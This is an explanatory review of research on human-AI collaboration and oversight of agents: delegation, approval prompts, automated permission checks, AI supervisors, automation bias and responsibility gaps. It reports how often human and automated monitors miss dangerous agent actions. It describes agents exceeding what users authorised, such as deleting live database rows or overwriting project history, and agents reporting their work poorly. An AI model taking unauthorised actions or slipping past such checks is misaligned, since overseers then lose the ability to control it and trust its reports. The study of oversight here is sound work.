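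Language-model agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. A second agent, built on another company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the extracted data. The researchers' own checks were about as small, and the researchers call for larger independent audits. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems in it were probably out of date by the time it was published.

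Some combinations do better than the average. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing simulated stock scored 0.534 on average when a language model adjusted a standard ordering formula's advice before they decided. The better of the two alternatives, a person with the formula or a language model with the formula, scored 0.484. The combination therefore scored about 10% higher on a decision task. The test covered only three stock problems, so it is stronger evidence about those problems than about inventory control in general.

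### Why people hand over the wrong cases

Delegating some cases and keeping others can fail because people don't know which cases they are good at. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested this with image classification. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 100 photographs. One group could instead pass a photograph to an AI system without seeing its answer. They earned the same for a correct label whether they or the AI supplied it.

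The researchers also tried delegation in the other direction. The AI passed on every image where its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average score of people working alone. An earlier version of the article, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), gives the results:

| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
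| People delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI delegates to people | 87.0% |
| Someone always picks the right answer if either has it | 89.9% |

When people chose which images to delegate to the AI, the team did worse than the AI alone, but when the AI chose which to delegate to people, only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. The researchers constructed the pairs in which the AI delegated afterwards, by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had classified all 100 images. The result therefore doesn't show how people might be affected by receiving only the images that the AI finds hard.

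The researchers ran a second experiment to find out why. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Without advice, they delegated 13% of the images to the AI. When the researchers advised them to delegate every image they were not fully certain about, they delegated 34%, so they were willing to use the AI. Yet their accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Automating the delegation raised accuracy to 77.5%, still no better than the AI alone.

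Participants were generally more accurate when they were more certain. Of the images they kept, they got 87% right when fully certain and 43% right when least certain. But on the images that most people found difficult, average certainty was unrelated to how many people got the image right. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability metaknowledge, or knowing what one knows. In a later experiment, showing people the right answer after every image didn't improve their delegation.

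The researcher could make the same mistake with her trip. She might leave the familiar flight to the agent and choose a complicated connection herself because it looks straightforward to her. If she has never heard of transit visas, nothing about the connection will make her feel unsure.

### When the agent's confidence is a poor guide

The AI in the image experiment delegated well because its confidence matched its accuracy. Its average confidence was 76.9%, and it got 77% of the images right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much less benefit with a language model. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions, including ones that required expert knowledge, reading long documents or spotting deception. A program then chose between the model's answer and the people's, based on how confident each had been.

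On the test questions, GPT-5-mini alone scored 68.9%, a majority vote of the people scored 49.9%, and the combination scored 69.3%. Combining them could add little, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The program also missed most of those questions, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Xu and colleagues then took the questions where the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. A gap that small on fewer than 200 questions is weak evidence that people and the model do better together than either does alone. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

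The two studies used different tasks and people as well as different AIs, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. They still support two requirements for a team that divides the cases. The members must make different mistakes, and at least one of them must be able to tell when the other is more likely to be right.

### Joining in with planning and execution

When an agent handles a task with several steps, such as booking a trip, a person can take part in some of them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people, randomly assigned to four ways of using an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or change each step during execution, do both, or do neither. The table gives the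 share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book a return flight | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
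| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, people's involvement made no significant difference, but it did on particular tasks. The agent's plan for the currency exchange put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one unless somebody split the step. The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who could check each step sometimes corrected it. The plan for the alarms was right, and people who edited it made it worse. They may also have done slightly worse on the flight, though that difference could be due to chance.

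Editing the plan didn't make people better at judging it either. In the three tasks with flawed plans, most participants in every group trusted the plan. Taking part in planning also made the work more demanding and frustrating.

Involvement was assigned at random, so the experiment can show that it caused these differences, but not that there was complementarity, because nobody did the tasks without the agent. The participants also had no private reasons to prefer one result, and the instructions contained everything that mattered. They therefore couldn't benefit from knowing their own lives, which is the researcher's main advantage over her trip agent.

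### When people bring their own needs

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with 99 people who had relevant expertise or a real need for the work. In 150 sessions, they worked with an agent built on GPT-4o to plan trips, write the related-work section of a research paper, or analyse tables of data. Person and agent shared an editor, and either could act or send a message at any time. The participants then compared the result with one that a fully autonomous agent had produced from their initial request.

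The joint result was preferred in 86% of travel sessions, 74% of data sessions and 66% of writing sessions. Travel may have benefited most because people often leave preferences out of a first request. An agent that can ask which cities someone wants to see has an advantage over one that has to guess.

These figures show the value of involving a person, compared with leaving the agent to work alone. No group worked without the agent, so the figures can't show whether participants would have done better on their own. Participants also judged results they had helped to make, and may have favoured them for that reason.

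A larger set of tests replaced the people with a language model that played the user. The pair finished less often than the autonomous agent within the limit of 30 steps, but their finished work was often better. On travel plans with GPT-4o, the autonomous agent finished 87% of the time, and its finished plans had an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. The best collaborative version finished 74% of the time, and its finished plans averaged 0.67. If an unfinished plan counts as 0, the autonomous agent scores slightly higher, at 0.52 against 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collaboration scores higher by the same calculation, at 0.64 against 0.57.

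Real users finished every session because they pushed the work along themselves. But Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of those sessions, such as agents not reporting what they were doing or summarizing their work poorly. In 40% of sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by ignoring earlier feedback. People therefore spend some of their time managing the agent, and a fair comparison with people working alone would count that time.

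### Expertise and success in coding sessions

The controlled studies are small compared with the records that companies hold. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

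A language model read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce. The company counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved her aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
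|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failed with no code written, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the difference lay between novices and intermediate users. Knowledge of the subject also seemed to matter more than a career in software. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Agents also did more on their own when experts instructed them, taking about 12 actions per instruction compared with five for novices. People who know the subject may be able to give an agent more freedom because they can specify the job well and notice when the result is wrong.

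These are correlations, however. Anthropic compared sessions from similar occupations with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, but experts may still have chosen easier tasks or kept better-organised projects. The ratings could also create part of the pattern, because the model rated expertise partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look less expert. The evidence of success included the user's confirmation, which experienced users may be more likely to give.

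Even if expertise causes success, experts would presumably write better software than novices without an agent too. To find out whether experts improve on an agent's performance more than novices do, researchers would have to give both groups the same tasks, randomly assign who gets the agent, and have the agent try the tasks alone.

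## Whether human oversight catches an agent's mistakes

Oversight means that a person monitors, approves, stops or corrects what an agent does. In the off-switch models, it helps only if the person stops enough bad actions without stopping too many good ones. Those models don't establish how often people stop each kind of action, but researchers and companies have begun to measure how often people catch mistakes, mostly with coding and web-browsing agents.

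### Three ways to oversee an agent

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, or check the results afterwards. For the trip, the researcher could answer a prompt before every purchase, follow the agent's log while it searches, or read the finished itinerary.

If she reviews the itinerary after the purchase, she can't recover the $450 unless the ticket is refundable. Interrupting the agent works only if she reacts before the payment goes through, which may take just a second. Requiring her approval reliably gives her time to stop the purchase, but she also has to check every harmless action.

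A law can require oversight, but the overseer still needs certain things to do it well:

| What she needs | To approve each action | To monitor and interrupt | To review results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | What the action will do and why the agent proposes it | A current view of what the agent is doing | The result, with the sources and assumptions behind it |
| Understanding | Enough to foresee the effects of one action | Enough to notice that a run is going wrong | Enough to tell a right answer from a plausible one |
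| Time | A pause before every action | Steady attention, and a chance to react before the next irreversible action | Time to check before anyone relies on the result |
| Power to intervene | A block that holds until she answers | A stop control that works at once | A way to undo or redo the work |
| Motive | A reason to read the fiftieth prompt as closely as the first | A reason to keep watching when nothing happens | A reason to doubt work that looks finished |

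A prompt that reads "Buy this ticket for $450?" lets the researcher approve or stop the purchase but gives her very little information for deciding. Her motives are also mixed, because she is using the agent to save time and each check takes time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users of agents have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe.

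### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on several plans, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but an outside research firm recorded whether the tester approved it.

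The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the full table:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the check and the testers, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point more than the check would have stopped alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands also looked less dangerous to people.

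Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. A long run of harmless prompts could cause this drop by getting people used to clicking "yes". However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

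Anthropic ran this study on its own product and benefits commercially if customers let the agent work unattended for longer. Developers guarding their own files might well stop more than 13.6% of the commands, since the testers had no project of their own to protect and knew less about what a command might damage. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made the task easier.

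The study does not report how often testers refused safe commands, and approval helps only if they rarely do. In the earlier example of the $450 ticket, a researcher who caught 80% of unwanted tickets could reject up to about 13% of wanted ones before approval stopped helping. If she catches only 13.6%, that limit falls to about 2%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may do different work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more harmless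 sessions in one mode than the other, the percentages would differ even if both modes were equally safe.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. On its own, this is weak evidence of carelessness, since attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern what users want, which users know better than a command's side effects. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they find the mistakes in plans. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most participants trusted the flawed plans.

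Many users also turn off the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands. Without an automated check, these users may have no check at all.

### Reviewing a finished result

An agent could instead finish its work and leave the user to check the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Microsoft Research, reports three studies of how well people do this. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and keeps a trace, a record of its plan and actions with screenshots of the pages it visited.

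In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and used the ordinary trace to check its work. One task was to compare annual passes with day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza and two side dishes, read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

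The second study compared three summaries of a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect how hard those tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one.

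For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
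| Confidence after recognising a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from right answers, because participants rejected two of these with the original display and none with the new one. So people found mistakes about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. Even the time saved could be due to chance in a study this small.

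The effect on confidence may matter more. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than people who accepted a right one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident. This evidence is also weak, because the confidence interval for the increase barely excludes zero.

One possible cause is the checklist's green ticks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still received a tick.

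Everyday reviewers may catch fewer mistakes than these participants, who knew that their only job was to judge the answers. Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which defeats the purpose of delegating it. Listing the agent's assumptions still seems useful, though the agent can list only those it identifies.

### Watching and interrupting

Before the default changed, many of Claude Code's users had already moved from approving actions to watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it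 stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when needed. This is plausible, since a person who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and the old default settings pushed newcomers toward approving each action. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised how little intervention had increased, and experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

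Researchers can't tell from an interruption rate how many mistakes users missed. To find out, they would have to plant mistakes in sessions that people are only watching. Users also often interrupt for reasons other than correcting a mistake. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

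People are also less involved when the work is more complex. When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

An agent can make monitoring easier by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks grew more complex, its questions increased faster than users' interruptions did. However, an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

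### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley describe a broader problem, overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. They list workload and the automation's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

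A person can approve a bad action without being biased, as the less-informed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model sometimes does. The term "biased" fits better when the person had the information to see the mistake and accepted it anyway. For example, the participant with the pizza order could have counted the items in the cart.

An agent's reliability can make the bias worse. If one command in ten is dangerous, a user who reads the approval prompts will soon catch one, but if only one in 1,000 is dangerous, she can approve hundreds without reading them and see no bad result.

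The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) found a similar problem in industrial plants and called it an irony of automation. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain an irony as a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce. Designers automate a process partly because people make mistakes, and then rely on people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. To take over, an operator needs the manual skill to steady the process and enough knowledge to diagnose the fault. Both come from practice, which the automation has taken away, so even an experienced operator may lose them after a long period of only monitoring. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's point to people who check the output of language models.

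Monitoring is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper, raises this as a problem for self-driving cars that rely on a human driver in an emergency. Someone who approves an agent's commands is kept busier by a steady stream of prompts, but the task is still difficult because nearly all of them are harmless.

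*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how such effects change with the degree of automation. It used the four stages described by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and treated a system as more automated if it covered later stages or did more within a stage. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people with a poorer understanding of the situation and made them perform worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear when automation moved beyond analysing information to choosing an action. This suggests the researcher is better able to spot a bad ticket if the agent compares the options and leaves the choice to her.

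Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to complex work. They accept the criteria for choosing the 18 studies as reasonable, but argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so the experiments can't support predictions about them. A coding agent that can run any command on a company's servers is probably closer to the complex systems they describe than to a laboratory task. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test whether users of agents lose track of what is happening, but not a basis for predicting how much worse they would perform.

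### Fatigue, skill loss and a possible feedback loop

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues extended Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarised their conclusion as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people begin to approve them without paying attention. Over time, people also get less practice at the underlying work, and newcomers may never learn it. They then lack the knowledge to recognise a bad result.

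This could also affect how agents are trained, because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later mistakes harder to find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this could happen but don't claim to have observed it.

The evidence is better for fatigue than for lasting skill loss. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study happened within single sessions, so a break might restore people's attention, whereas a lost skill takes practice to recover. For skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts and early studies of tasks such as essay writing. A study that followed the same users for months and measured how many planted mistakes they caught would be more convincing.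 The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users doesn't look like people giving up on oversight, but their judgement could still be getting worse.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a plan she must keep in mind. They partly accept a second objection, that better explanations would solve the problem, but warn that explanations can also increase unjustified trust. The Microsoft studies give this warning some support.

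They propose six kinds of remedy. The examples in the last column apply them to a university travel office.

| Remedy | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's | The researcher writes down what could change her plans before she sees any flights |
| Better choice of decisions | People approve only what needs judgement, in batches, and software checks the rest | She approves the flight and hotel together |
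| Monitoring of oversight | The organisation plants errors and tracks how long reviews take | The office sometimes inserts a ticket for the wrong month |
| Training | People regularly do the work without the agent | Staff book one trip in ten by hand |
| Limits on workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Nobody approves bookings for more than an hour at a time |
| Role design | Overseers have expertise, gain from careful work and don't profit from approving | The reviewer has no target for the number of bookings |

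Planted errors directly measure whether a reviewer catches mistakes. The tester study used this method, with one planted error per person. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Several of the remedies require an organisation, since a researcher booking her own trip has nobody to rotate with. She can still record her own view first, which would prompt her to think about her father before the agent's shortlist takes her attention.

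### Leaving routine approval to an automated check

Anthropic responds to approval fatigue by letting software handle routine approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgement, but they and Anthropic disagree about how much of the work such checks can take over.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, and so do edits inside the project folder. For most other actions, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and decides whether the user authorised the next one. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass leans toward blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders anything the first flagged. When the check blocks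 an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent returns to the user.

The full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of these cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, about 20 times as many as the full check.

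In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. The dinner invitation raised the same difficulty of judging what the user had consented to.

An invented example shows how such a check could help a human overseer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of which are dangerous. A person who is asked to approve every action and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones will stop 0.3 of them on average. A check that misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones will stop 1.7 dangerous actions and four harmless ones on average. If the person reviews only the blocked actions, she reads about six prompts, and nearly a third concern a real danger, so she has good reason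 to read each one. However, she never sees the dangerous actions that the check allowed.

She may also be less prepared for the prompts that do reach her. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's warning that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts. If she no longer sees routine commands, she may not know what the agent has been doing when a difficult one arrives. This is a reason to give her a summary with each prompt and some regular practice, rather than make her approve 1,000 commands.

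Anthropic writes that switching to the check is arguably a step backward for people who already review every action carefully. It still recommends that users of the newer version personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How well AI supervisors judge when to intervene

An AI supervisor could go further than a safety check and look for ordinary mistakes, such as a refund of the wrong amount. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested five language models as supervisors of agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, where the agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and adjusted stock records. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could allow the action or replace it with another. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

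To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the agent's action. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's replacement action and five times from its original action, then compared the success rates. They also subtracted 5 points for each intervention to account for the disruption.

| Supervisor | Interventions in failing runs (of 62) | Rise in success on failing runs | False alarms (of 25 successful runs) | Net score |
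|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 | 18.1 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but their interventions raised the success rate by less than 50 points. They were better at recognising that a run needed help than at giving the right help at the right moment.

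The supervisors might have recognised weak agents rather than mistakes, because all the failing runs came from three weaker agents and 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger one. To check this, Canale and Soulis showed four of the supervisors six more successful runs by the weaker agents. False alarms were less common on the weaker agents' successful runs than on the stronger agent's, so the supervisors don't seem to have judged runs by which agent produced them.

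GPT-6.1 Sol was better at correcting failures in hindsight than at preventing them live. When it saw a complete run and knew that the run had failed, its single correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points. When it supervised the same runs live, the success rate rose by 30.6 points. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tests. A company that picks a supervisor for its skill at analysing past failures could therefore get one that does poorly at live supervision.

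The test also contained far more failures than most real work would. If only one run in 100 were heading for failure, GPT-6.1 Sol would gain about 26 points on that run under the benchmark's scoring and lose about 59 to false alarms on the other 99. Claude Haiku 5.5, which raised fewer false alarms, would still gain slightly more than it lost. These estimates are rough because they depend on only 25 successful runs.

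Canale and Soulis did not have people supervise the same runs, so the results can't show whether a person would have done better. The supervisors also couldn't ask anyone questions, so the test covers only mistakes they could recognise from the run itself.

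## Which decisions should stay with people

People may have good reasons to keep a decision even if they miss most of an agent's mistakes. The agent might do serious harm, someone may need to be accountable for the result, or people may value making the choice themselves. These reasons apply to different decisions and call for different kinds of control.

### The argument from safety

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows as they cede more control to an agent. A full argument from that claim to the title's conclusion needs four premises:

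1. The more an agent may decide and do without a person, the more harm it can cause.
2. A person who keeps some control can prevent part of that harm.
3. Nobody keeps that control over a fully autonomous agent.
4. Some of the possible harm is so serious that the benefits of full autonomy don't justify it.

A trip agent with a payment card can waste money in ways that an agent without one can't. The harm people should expect also depends on how likely each mistake is and on what happens while the agent waits for an answer.

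Suppose a bank's agent estimates a 70% chance that a thief is using the researcher's card. She is on an eight-hour flight, and the thief, if there is one, spends $100 an hour. Freezing the card by mistake would cause her about $40 worth of trouble. If the agent freezes the card at once, the expected loss is 0.3 × $40 = $12. If it waits for her to land, it is 0.7 × $800 = $560. Waiting is much worse here, even if she always answers correctly.

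The condition for deferring in the off-switch model can include this kind of delay. If D is the average loss from waiting for the person, deferring to her is better than acting when

(1 − p)cL > p(1 − a)G + D.

As before, p is the probability that the action is good, c is the share of bad actions she catches, a is the share of good ones she approves, L is the loss from a bad action, and G is the gain from a good one. For the $450 ticket, suppose p is 0.95, L is 300, G is 100, and a is 0.95, meaning she wrongly rejects 5% of the tickets she wants. If she catches 80% of unwanted tickets, her control prevents an average loss of 12 and gives up an average gain of 4.75, so it is worth having only if D is below 7.25. If she catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study, it isn't worth having even without a delay.

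Oversight also takes work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI rules, points out that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main benefit of an agent, working by itself.

These replies count against having a person approve every action, but they are much weaker against limits a person sets in advance. Setting a $1,200 card limit takes one careful decision, and the harness then enforces it on every payment without tiring a reviewer or causing delay. The bank's agent has this kind of limit, since it can only freeze a card, and the bank can easily reverse a freeze.

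One agent can also repeat the same mistake in every case it handles, a risk that supports the safety argument but doesn't show up in average error rates. Suppose 1,000 clerks each book one trip, and each has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong month. About ten travellers will have a bad ticket. If one agent instead books all 1,000 trips, with a 1% chance of a fault that makes it misread every date, the average is still ten bad tickets. But the agent will usually produce none and occasionally produce 1,000, which could ruin a travel company that can survive ten bad tickets every day.

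How much the argument rules out depends on what counts as full autonomy. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the bank's agent might reach the top level, since its customers can only read a log and switch it off. Forbidding that agent would make them less safe. The argument is more convincing for an agent that can run any command, contact anyone and widen its own permissions, because nobody can say how bad its worst mistake would be. People need to keep control of such an agent's scope, even if they let it decide most actions within that scope. Someone also has to enforce the limits, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

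### Responsibility gaps

An agent could be safer than a person on average and still leave nobody to answer for the harm it does. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, quotes his claim that some machines can change the rules they act on while they operate, so that nobody controls them well enough to take responsibility for what they do. The argument runs as follows:

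1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the actions of a machine that learns as it operates.
3. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm those actions cause.

Matthias's worry seems to apply to language-model agents. An agent's model usually doesn't change during a task, but nobody wrote the model's rules, and its developers can't predict every choice the agent makes.

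Matthias thought this left a choice between accepting such machines, along with their responsibility gaps, and giving up their convenience. The gaps are a reason to leave a decision to people only if someone has to be responsible for decisions of that kind. Robert Sparrow assumed this about war, and argued that autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody could be responsible for what they do. The same assumption is plausible for a prison sentence but not for a hotel booking.

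The claim about control is also open to doubt. Johnson reports that Santoro and colleagues reply by pointing out that people already bear responsibility for outcomes they couldn't control. Under strict liability, for example, a company may have to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Others argue that answering for dangerous products is part of being an engineer.

Strict liability solves only part of the problem, because responsibility covers several things. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes five responsibility gaps. The last column of the table applies them to a travel company whose agent books a flight for the wrong month.

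| Gap | What is missing | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to explain publicly what went wrong | A log, and a manager who must answer questions about it |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Perhaps nothing, if everyone took reasonable care |
| Compensation | Someone to pay for the harm | A rule that the company refunds the ticket, whoever was at fault |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent or reduce the harm | A contract that requires the company to test how the agent reads dates |
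| Virtue | Someone who tries to make a habit of taking responsibility for the machine | A manager who looks for such errors before customers complain |

Most of these remedies don't require a person to choose the flight. A traveller can get her money back from the company even if no human there saw her booking. Responsibility is therefore a stronger reason to keep a named person or company answerable for an agent than to keep each decision with a person.

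Johnson goes further and argues that a technology can never create a responsibility gap by itself. Accountability is a relationship in which one party owes another an explanation and may face consequences. People set up such relationships through laws, contracts and professional codes, and they can do so even for machines that nobody fully understands. If a gap appears, it will be because developers, regulators and customers accepted an arrangement that left nobody accountable. Johnson also wants to keep humans responsible because this puts pressure on developers to make their products safe.

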